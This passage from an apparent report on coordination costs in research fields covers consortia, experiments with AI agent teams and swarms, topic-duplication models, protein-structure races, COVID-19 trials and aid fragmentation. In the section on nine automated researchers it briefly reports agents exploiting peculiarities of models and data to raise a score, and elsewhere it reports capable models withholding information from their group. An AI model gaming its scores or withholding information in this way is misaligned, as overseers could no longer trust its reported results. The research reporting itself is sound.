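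Pairs in this experiment couldn't divide the pictures between them, so they had to coordinate without the main advantage of having a second person. Straub and colleagues also tested only pairs, so their results can't show how coordination costs grow with group size. They do suggest that consultation is worthwhile when the question is hard, accuracy matters more than speed, and one party knows something the other doesn't. A new group in a field might benefit a good deal from talking to an established one about a technical problem, while two established groups might do better working separately.

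### Separate organisations

Unlike students, editors and volunteer programmers, organisations have to protect budgets and answer to boards. Few studies measure what happens as more organisations work together. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied American research projects and found, in papers published in 2005 and 2007, that projects spread over more universities tended to coordinate less and achieve less. If that pattern is general, a count of meetings will miss some of the coordination costs of adding organisations, because it leaves out work that didn't fit together because nobody met to coordinate it.

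Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, draws on almost four decades of applying for, coordinating and judging research grants. He writes about large EU-funded consortia, in which many institutions commit to delivering joint results by fixed dates. He thinks five to ten partners can often coordinate directly, while ten to twenty need formal structures. With twenty to thirty-five, he finds it becomes difficult to combine the partners' work, and with more than thirty-five the work is combined mostly in name.

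Müller calls these thresholds a hypothesis and says they vary with how much the partners depend on each other. They come from experience rather than measurement. The lowest threshold is close to Provan and Kenis's equally untested limit of six to eight members for shared governance.

Müller's description of the largest consortia is more useful than the numbers. A consortium with fifty partners divides the work into packages, and the partners in each package report upwards. They then spend most of their time writing to the coordinator and little of it solving problems with each other. Because funders want proof of cooperation, the consortium produces documents that describe it. Müller worries that language models will make this worse, since they can write summaries that make disagreements look settled. A funder that judged coordination by reports alone might then think it was improving when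 it was getting worse.

He expects that open communities can grow much larger than consortia without running into these problems, because their members can choose whom to work with and which shared tools to use. Most shared fields are more like open communities than consortia. Two institutes that study different risks can go for years without speaking, whereas two editors of the same article have to settle on one opening sentence. The results from teams therefore probably overstate coordination costs for actors whose work is only loosely connected.

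In other respects, coordination is harder in a shared field than in a team. Wikipedia's slow growth in supervision depends on administrators having the authority to end disputes and on contributors accepting it. Where actors have no common superior, the exponents for arguments and reverts are a better guide to how coordination costs grow than the exponent for administrators. Each link probably takes more work too. Two editors can settle a point in a few messages, but two organisations may need a contract, a budget and the approval of both directors.

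If a field grows from 10 organisations to 40, the number of possible pairs rises about seventeenfold, from 45 to 780. With Wikipedia's exponent of 1.3, total coordination would grow only sixfold, and each organisation would spend about 50% more time on it. Across Wikipedia's subjects, the exponent ranges from 1.1 to 1.5, which would put the increase for each organisation between 15% and 100%.

The exponent in this calculation comes from people editing encyclopedia articles, who work very differently from organisations with staff and grants. Müller proposes that consortia record their meeting hours and their ratio of coordinating staff to research staff as early warnings of trouble. If fields of different sizes collected the same figures, researchers could estimate an exponent for organisations directly.

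## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Researchers can run one AI agent or ten on the same task, with the same tools and total budget, and change only the number of agents or who may talk to whom. Nobody can run a similar experiment by giving the same problem to five research institutes, then to fifty.

Agents differ from organisations in ways that limit how far the results apply to them. Copies of one model share habits, so ten copies are much less varied than ten organisations. They also have no budgets or reputations to defend. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that an agent can pass on what it knows with about as much effort as acting on it, whereas people may need many meetings before they start work. The experiments are therefore a reasonable test of dividing up a task and passing information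 between the parts, but a poor test of bargaining over money or credit.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A single agent competed with four kinds of team, and each team had the same total budget of computation as the single agent:

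- Three independent agents worked separately, and a final step put their answers together without comparing them.
- Three agents debated the task over three rounds.
- A hub, in the form of a coordinating agent, gave work to three others and checked what came back.
- A hybrid team had a hub and also some direct contact between the other agents.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team, relative to single agent | Best team, relative to single agent |
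|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular case.

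Transcripts from the two extreme tasks help explain the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations, while a single agent had to do all three in turn and covered each thinly. In Minecraft, one agent can make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team with a hub assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to a second (although all of them could already see the inventory) and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up budget that the agents needed for thinking.

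Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the statistical term for the rule, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not as a universal principle. That seems right, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time on the office tasks and a debating team still did slightly better.

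### Errors with and without a check

Kim and colleagues estimated from the transcripts that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, debating agents by 7.8 and a team with a hub by 4.4. The independent agents' mistakes entered the final answer unchecked, whereas a hub can catch mistakes first.

These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause, and do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, the single agent failed 53% of the time, independent agents 63%, and a team with a hub 54%. The factor had no significant effect on success by itself once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. It was associated with lower success on tasks where a single agent already did well, and that result held after adjusting for the use of only six benchmarks. So there is evidence for central checking,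 but it is much weaker than the ratio between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

The experiment was also a harsh test of independent teams. To isolate the effect of working in parallel, Kim and colleagues deliberately left out any vote or comparison, but separate attempts only help if somebody can recognise a success and discard the failures. A shared field in which nobody assesses the competing results might have the same problem, however many good results it produces.

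Hybrid teams, which added more contact between agents to a hub, succeeded about as often as teams with a hub alone (45.2% against 46.3%) but needed 60% more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. They also had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who did what (12.4% against 1.8%).

### How the work grows with the number of agents

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, three independent agents 11.4, and three debating agents 26.1. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* with the formula

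*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724

For large groups, doubling the number of agents would multiply the turns by about 3.3, compared with 2.5 for arguments on Wikipedia and 4 for possible pairs. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, almost 22 times as many as for one.

The evidence for this is limited, though. The main runs used only one to four agents, and the fit doesn't separate the effect of the number of agents from that of their arrangement. Agents that debated took more than twice as many turns as the same number working independently. Across all 260 combinations, the number of agents had no significant effect of its own on success.

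In a side test with up to nine agents, an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in teams of seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in smaller teams when its agents debated, and gained little beyond five agents when they coordinated through a central hub.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. The tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, and Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum. But a customer would care about the total, since the job is the same whatever the size of the team. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest. Larger teams might still be worth the extra money if they built better applications, but this test did not measure quality.

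Kim and colleagues used their measurements to build a statistical model that predicts how well a team will do. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little when predicting success rates.

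The full model is better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone. For three newer AI models, it ranked the hybrid team first every time, but a hub or a debate worked better in each case.

### Swarms that write software

Anthropic's study used much larger groups. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's findings. This is mostly pooled work, because an agent that misses a flaw does not delay the others. Agents working this way and running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents running the same model found 21 with 6.5 million.

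The swarm's lead is partly due to the rules. The independent agents had to stay within the core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at similar cost. They had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. Using both methods was worthwhile here, with very little duplicated effort.

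Anthropic then tested agents on a task where their work was closely connected. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared body of code. To change the shared version, an agent submitted a pull request, which took effect only when somebody merged it. With the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. At 80 agents, those models opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. Many requests conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

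Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their requests, but largely by avoiding joint work. The typical agent wrote almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests while also doing a good deal of work on shared files.

Anthropic sees the agents that kept to their own files as a failure. Parnas would probably have been less critical, since he advised dividing programs so that people could work separately. Separate files are sensible if the parts fit together at the end, but nothing in the games suggests that they did. All the swarms produced bad games, with baffling controls and a pace that no human player could follow, so a high share of merged work does not prove that the result is good.

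Anthropic also tried telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. The hub mattered more in Kim and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the software itself sent all the work through it, while only a line in the instructions established Anthropic's chief executive. This is a reason to doubt that just announcing a coordinator can make a field better coordinated.

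Another of Anthropic's tests isolates the harm from dividing information among agents. Four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other Claude models only 17 to 36% of the time. The groups made these errors even though the agents could talk freely, because agents failed to mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

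### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and each had to name its own line of work in the shared code. Eighteen of them picked the same name, "mvp-game-loop", so there were at most 13 different names among the 30 agents.

The agents also made similar choices about more important things than names. Anthropic asked one swarm to build something impressive and let each agent pick its own project. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all began sending requests at high frequency, and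 in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This is an extreme form of the problem of shared assumptions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run the same model. Organisations vary even more, though hiring people from the same few courses could make them more alike.

### Nine automated researchers

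Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which varied starting points made a large difference. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of using a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered, from 0% if it ended up no better than its teacher to 100% if it did as well as it could have with ideal training.

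Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Each agent was given its own vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and they shared their findings on a forum. When Anthropic left out the starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 69%, almost three times the human figure. The starting points therefore added nearly 30 percentage points. But too much direction did harm, and agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps made much less progress.

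The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, two kinds of task that the agents had not seen. It gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use. Anthropic tested only one idea there and used a simple score, so the trial may have missed possible improvements. But the agents also tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with, and nine agents pursuing the same score can share that weakness even if they try different ideas.

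A follow-up study offers less evidence that variety helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents running Opus 4.8 to correct ten common faults in language models. The agents again converged on similar ideas. For sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Yet their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and giving five agents five different ideas from human researchers did not help.

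The two results may be compatible. The agents in the follow-up began with a survey of published methods, and for several of the faults the literature already pointed to a good method. Trying many approaches is most valuable when nobody knows which will work, as Nelson argued about aircraft. The earlier agents' hints also gave only a vague direction, while each later agent got a specific proposal that it had to try first.

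Chen and colleagues also removed the forum from one run, so the agents could no longer read each other's results. The agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each setup was run only once, but the result is slight evidence against the idea that researchers do better when they share less.

### Which findings may fade

Some of these weaknesses are already disappearing. Sonnet 5 could merge its work in large swarms, which Sonnet 4.6 could not do. Mythos 5 was far better than the other Claude models at bringing out what each member of a group knew. The main runs by Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

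Better models may also reduce the need for teams. If the 45% threshold holds, a single agent may do well enough next year on a task where a team helps today. But people will then give agents harder tasks, and teams may be useful again for those.

There is less reason to expect cooperation to improve automatically. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compared eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped those models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that were willing but less able. These models are also older, but the remedies resemble those a field of organisations might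 try.

Two findings don't depend much on the quality of the model. When a task consists of three steps in a fixed order, a second agent has nothing to do, however capable it is. And copies of one model will still resemble each other, because they are the same model.

Early results from mixing different models, an obvious remedy for the second problem, are modest. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed debating teams scored 2 percentage points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams with a hub scored 12.6 points lower. Most of these mixtures paired a strong model with a weak one, so any benefit from variety came with a loss of ability. Mixing models of equal strength would be a fairer test, and a closer parallel to adding an independent organisation to a field.

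## How much effort is duplicated, and when that is waste

Copies of one AI model duplicate each other's work because they produce similar ideas. Actors with nothing in common also duplicate work by chance if they choose topics without checking what others are doing.

### Choosing topics without looking

Suppose *n* actors each pick one of *K* equally attractive topics at random. By the formula for the chance that at least one actor does something, somebody picks a given topic with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*. The expected number of topics covered is therefore

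*K*(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*)

With 100 topics, the formula gives these results:

| Actors | Topics covered | Topics added by the last actor | Actors who share a topic with someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 50 | 39.5 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 300 | 95.1 | 0.05 | 95% |

If 100 actors each pick one of 100 topics at random, they cover about 63 topics. The other 37 get no attention, and 37 of the actors add no new topic. The hundredth actor has a 37% chance of picking a topic that nobody else has, so it adds 0.37 of a topic on average.

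With only ten actors, the expected loss is less than half a topic. While actors are few compared with topics, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of actors, because every pair has the same 1% chance of choosing the same topic. A register of who is doing what is therefore hardly worth the trouble for ten actors, but it could help a hundred actors cover up to 37 more topics.

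Real topics aren't equally attractive, which makes the overlap worse. Suppose ten fashionable topics draw half of all choices and the other ninety draw the rest. A hundred actors then cover only about 48 topics. Each fashionable topic gets five actors on average, while each of the others has a 57% chance of getting none. Some of this crowding is useful if the fashionable topics deserve more work, but in this model a topic is covered as soon as one actor picks it.

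In genetics, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect even highly promising human genes that they could study with current technology. The possible reasons it lists include the supply of reagents, grant support and junior researchers' career prospects, all of which can make a well-studied gene the safer choice.

Visible commitments help because latecomers can avoid topics that others have taken. If actors choose one after another and each can see the earlier choices, a hundred actors cover all hundred topics. If only the last fifty look at earlier choices, the group covers about 90 topics, compared with about 70 if only the first fifty look. A register therefore helps most when newcomers consult it, but they must also act on what they find, and many of the researchers using PROSPERO did not.

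### What self-interest guarantees

Actors who can see each other's choices may still crowd onto one topic if its reward is large enough. Game theorists call this a covering problem. Each topic has a value, the field gets that value once if anyone works on the topic, and each actor picks the topic that brings it the largest reward. Kitcher's chemists, who move to the less popular method when the favourite gets crowded, face a similar choice.

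Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that under certain conditions a field of self-interested actors achieves at least half of the best possible value once no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. The theorem, restated in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016), requires that an extra actor never reduce the field's total value, and that it add less the more work others are already doing. Each actor's reward must also be at least what the field would lose if that actor dropped out, and all the rewards together must not exceed the total value.

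The proof compares the current total, *X*, with the best possible total, *Y*. Suppose each actor considers moving, alone, to the topic it would have in the best arrangement. Because of diminishing returns, these separate moves would add amounts that sum to at least *Y* − *X*, so the rewards for moving also sum to at least that much. Nobody wants to move, so the current rewards are at least as large. But the current rewards can't exceed *X*, so *X* is at least *Y* − *X*, and therefore at least half of *Y*.

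Achieving half of the possible value can still be a poor result. Suppose one topic is worth 100, another 99 topics are worth 1 each, and actors on the same topic split its value equally. If a hundred laboratories all choose the big topic, each gets 1, and none would gain by switching. The field produces 100 out of a possible 199, and no one works on the other 99 topics.

Altruism does not improve the guarantee. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an example that holds for any degree of altruism. In terms of charities, suppose one can work on malaria or tuberculosis, and the other can work on malaria or do nothing. If the first is working on malaria and the second is idle, neither can improve the outcome alone, because switching to tuberculosis would leave malaria uncovered and a second malaria project would add nothing. To cover both diseases, they have to agree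 to change together.

Changing the rewards helps more. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) studies how to set each actor's reward according to how many others are on the same topic. By the paper's formulas, splitting the value equally and rewarding each actor for exactly what it adds both guarantee only about half of the optimum when there are many actors. The best rule they found guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, even in the worst case. A hundred actors choosing blindly happen to cover the same share of topics, but only on average and among equal topics.

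A central planner may not be able to guarantee much more. Paccagnan and Marden note that for a broader class of problems with diminishing returns, there is a known limit to what any reasonably fast algorithm can guarantee, and in the hardest cases it is also about 63%. Planners and actors who choose for themselves both usually face easier cases and do better than this.

The guarantee disappears altogether if everyone who finishes gets full credit. In a university course project, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) imagine as many topics as researchers, with one topic worth slightly more than the rest. If later finishers get as much credit as the first, everyone picks that topic, and a hundred researchers produce about a hundredth of what they could have. Giving latecomers 90% of the full credit hardly helps, because a topic worth 12% more than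 the others would still attract everyone.

### Using credit to spread researchers out

Some apparent unfairness in science may therefore be useful. People often complain that certain questions bring too much credit and that certain researchers get too much. Kleinberg and Oren showed in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that either kind of misallocation can make a community more productive.

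Suppose two equally able researchers each have a 50% chance of success on whichever of two projects they choose. Project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 7. If both work on A and split the credit when both succeed, each expects 3.75. A researcher who moved to B would expect only 3.5, so both stay. Their combined expected value is 7.5, but it would be 8.5 if one of them moved.

Either fault in how the community gives credit would correct this. If it gives B credit for 8 although B is only worth 7, a researcher who moves to B expects 4, so one of them moves. If it instead gives the more famous researcher all the credit for A whenever both succeed, the other expects only 2.5 from A and moves to B. In both cases the expected value of the work rises to 8.5.

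To get such adjustments right, somebody has to know the value and difficulty of each project. Carmon and colleagues point out that Kleinberg and Oren's corrections have to be calculated centrally, and that finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general. In practice, readers, editors and prize committees give out the credit, and they don't try to spread researchers across projects. The famous researcher's advantage could also drive a newcomer out of the field instead of into project B.

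Fear of losing a race may prevent some duplication without a planner. In Carmon and colleagues' model, researchers also suffer when somebody else solves their problem, so they avoid crowded topics. With a suitable penalty and equally able researchers, this raises the guaranteed minimum from half to more than two-thirds of the best possible result. The model does not consider that researchers might instead stay on a crowded topic and hurry.

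### Races to solve the same protein

Duplication is hard to measure because teams that lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this problem by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, before publication. The archive usually keeps the structure private for two to six months, until the paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied the other's deposit.

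Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. These figures are a minimum for duplication in the field because they leave out teams that gave up or changed direction earlier.

Losing a race was less damaging than researchers feared. The losing paper got 21% fewer citations and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, but it was only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Five years later, the researchers who lost were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

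The priority rule is weaker in practice than in theory, where the winner gets all the credit. The loser gets 44% of the two papers' combined citations. If those citations don't reduce the winner's, credit in this field resembles the case in which every finisher gets nearly full credit, and the theoretical guarantee of half the optimum no longer holds. Hill and Stein's figures don't show how many citations the winner would have had without a rival.

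Credit also depended on reputation. A high-reputation laboratory got 65% of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known laboratory got 46% when it beat a high-reputation one. This resembles the unequal credit that Kleinberg and Oren describe, though nobody has shown that it leads little-known laboratories to work on neglected proteins.

Hill and Stein asked in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) whether races make the work worse. They estimated each protein structure's potential from facts researchers could see beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The archive scores quality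 by objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve.

There is a good case that competition itself lowers quality, although important proteins may also be harder to solve. Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover many kinds of protein, and who publish only about 20% of their structures in journals. Quality falls less steeply with potential in these groups than in others, which difficulty alone would not explain. In a separate experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer checks on a project when the description made it sound more competitive.

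Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion in total since 1971. The repeats were useful, but most would have been unnecessary if the first team had taken more time. The waste therefore comes partly from rushing the first project, and a funder who refused to pay for the second would be left with the poor structures.

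### COVID-19 trials

In early 2020, hospitals and companies around the world began testing treatments for COVID-19, often the same ones. Janet Woodcock, who led the American government's work on treatments, judged that only 5% of more than 400 trials were "randomized and adequately powered". A trial is adequately powered if it has enough patients to detect a plausible effect. The trade magazine PharmTech (2021) reported her complaint that a "plethora of small, single-center trials", most without control groups, had led to waste and duplication.

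*Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* shows that many trials were far too small. It covered trials registered by 3 April 2020, and the typical randomised trial planned for 134 patients per group. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. By the standard approximation, a trial with 134 per group has about a 19% chance. The review *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites a finding that late-phase American trials had less than a 25% chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in deaths.

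Woodcock's 5% is at the low end of the estimates. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* assessed early trials for redundancy, design and feasibility, and found that only 29.9% met its criteria for being informative. It counted missing or inadequate blinding as a fault, although blinding matters less when the outcome measured is death.

RECOVERY, a COVID-19 trial led from Britain, enrolled almost 40,000 people at more than 180 sites in 14 months and tested more treatments than any other trial, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PJ view*. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found that the typical early trial aimed for 100 participants, so RECOVERY's participants could have filled about 400 such trials.

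These trials did more harm than two teams solving the same protein, because they competed for patients. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, warned that similar trials running in parallel may reduce each other's enrolment. A patient in a trial too small to give an answer can't usually join a larger one at the same time. Kitcher's condition about critical mass applies, because doctors may learn nothing from ten trials that each have a tenth of the necessary patients.

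Statisticians can still pool small trials if they use the same treatment, a similar control group and the same outcome. Twenty such trials with 100 patients each include as many people as one with 2,000, but many early trials had no control group. RECOVERY's patients were spread over more than 180 sites, so it is evidence for a shared protocol and a hub at least as much as for involving fewer hospitals. A joint trial can also need fewer patients because its treatments share a control group. One trial of ten treatments needs eleven groups, instead of the twenty needed for ten separate comparisons.

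RECOVERY also built on smaller trials. REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, includes a case study of Peter Horby, who helped run small trials of two antiviral drugs in China in January and February 2020. According to the case study, both drugs seemed to have potential but needed larger trials. Universities write these case studies to show their research at its best. A few small trials may be a cheap way to decide what a large one should test, but that is little reason to run hundreds at once.

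### Attention in large fields

Even when projects don't overlap, they compete for readers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

| Papers published in a year | Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | Papers among the most disruptive 5% overall |
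|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

A paper counts as disruptive, roughly, if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The most-cited papers change more slowly in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top fifty and the next year's is 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

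Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors stay close to those papers. They also suggest that when many new ideas arrive at once, the ideas compete for attention before any of them can spread. In the topic model, this would mean that a larger field concentrates more on fashionable topics, so extra researchers would overlap more than the formula for equal topics predicts.

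Larger fields produce more highly disruptive papers in total, even though these make up a smaller percentage of their output. If 8.8% of 1,000 papers are highly disruptive, that is 88 papers. The corresponding number is 360 in a field of 10,000 papers and 600 in a field of 100,000. A field a hundred times as large therefore produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. Each extra paper adds less, as the crowding exponent would also predict.

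It is also uncertain whether size is the cause. Fields usually grow as they mature, and a mature field might have settled ideas for good reasons. Chu and Evans found an effect of size after allowing for the passage of time, but say they cannot rule out other explanations. Citations are an indirect measure of progress, since a stable list of most-cited papers could mean either that a field has become closed to new ideas or that it got the basics right. Chu and Evans also measured size by the number of papers, which merging institutes would not necessarily reduce.

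### What the second project adds

A useful way to judge whether an apparent duplicate is waste is to ask what would have been lost without the second project. If the hundredth small, uncontrolled trial of a drug had not been run, probably nothing would have been lost, and other trials might have gained some patients.

Sometimes a repeated study catches a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Statistical design of Phase II/III clinical trials for testing therapeutic interventions* reports that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, seemed to work against COVID-19 in a small trial but failed in a larger one. Remdesivir failed in a small trial, but a larger one found that it shortened recovery. Doctors who stopped after the first result would have been wrong about both drugs. REF 2021 describes what seems to be the same small remdesivir trial as promising, which suggests how little a trial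 of that size can settle.

Replication also has diminishing returns. Suppose each study of whether a treatment works has a 20% chance of being wrong. Repeating the first study can then add at most 20% of the value of getting the answer right. If two independent studies agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 6%, so a third can add at most 6%. A team that could instead test a new treatment of similar value, with a 10% chance of success, should help with the second study but not the third.

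Two rival teams can also reach a result sooner than one. If each team is equally likely to need one, two or three years, a single team takes two years on average, while the faster of two takes about 1.6. The second team therefore saves about five months, even though half of the work looks redundant afterwards. That saving matters a great deal for a vaccine but very little for a protein that nobody plans to use soon. If the race also makes both teams careless, as it seems to in structural biology, the field may spend the time it saved correcting their mistakes.

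Where most attempts fail, a duplicate is mainly a second try. In the earlier example of a hundred actors and a hundred equal topics, perfect coordination produces 100 results and blind choice produces 63 if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the figures are 50 and 39. At 10% they are 10 and 9.5, so coordination gains almost nothing. A new field with many hard problems and few promising methods can therefore tolerate far more overlap than a field doing routine work, as long as the attempts on each problem fail for different reasons.

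Projects that begin as near-duplicates may also end up different in ways that matter. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race after their first experiments but before depositing a protein structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last stage. The teams that lost earlier also tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, and some built on the winner's result. This is a practical reason to announce results and plans early, while other teams can still change direction.

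The people proposing a second project are poorly placed to apply the test themselves, because they have a reason to believe their version is different. A funder can ask them which of their results would change a decision that the first project had already settled, and what they would work on instead if none would.

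## Whether more funders help or burden those they fund

A funder that questions applicants closely can prevent some wasted work, but answering takes time, and answering ten funders with ten sets of questions takes much more. Economists have studied this mostly in foreign aid, where dozens of governments and international bodies may support projects in the same poor country. Their results conflict and depend a good deal on the outcome measured and on how well the recipient's staff can cope.

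### How extra donors can do harm

Each funder has its own application, reports and visits. Suppose the application takes a charity 60 hours a year, and the reports and visits another 40. A charity with one funder then needs 100 hours a year for this work, while one that gets the same total from five funders needs 500. Those 500 hours are about 5% of working time for a charity with five full-time staff, and about 0.25% for one with a hundred. Müller adds that most requirements serve a legitimate purpose, including ethics reviews, data management plans and dissemination commitments, but that together they move effort from designing research to complying with rules.

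A donor with a small stake in a country also has little reason to care about other donors' projects there. Knack and Rahman modelled one consequence in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*. Donors need capable administrators to run their projects and can hire them from the local government. Suppose hiring one official is worth 10 to a donor's own project but does 30 worth of damage to all the other projects in the country. A donor that funds 10% of those other projects loses only 3, so it hires the official. If it funded half of them, it would lose 15 and would not hire her. A donor that cares about other donors' projects for their own sake will also be less inclined to hire her.

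Knack and Rahman tested this by comparing aid-recipient countries on an index of bureaucratic quality between 1982 and 2001. Quality tended to decline where many donors each gave a small share of the aid, and where less of the aid came from multilateral agencies such as the World Bank, which Knack and Rahman assumed to be more altruistic than single governments. Both results fit the model. But the index rates the bureaucracy as a whole and doesn't count officials who left to work for donors, so paperwork could have produced the same pattern. Some donors may also have kept their contributions small because the government was already getting worse.

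### What donors spend on administration

Donors pay for fragmentation too, because they need staff, offices and travel for each country they support. Anderson (2011), in *Aid fragmentation and donor transaction costs*, illustrates this with two donors, each giving $200 million, and two recipient countries. He assumes that giving *A* million dollars to one country costs 0.2*A*^0.7 million to administer, so a programme twice as large costs only about 1.6 times as much to administer. If each donor splits its money equally between the two countries, it spends about $10 million on administration. If each donor supports a different country, it spends about $8 million, and each country still receives $200 million.

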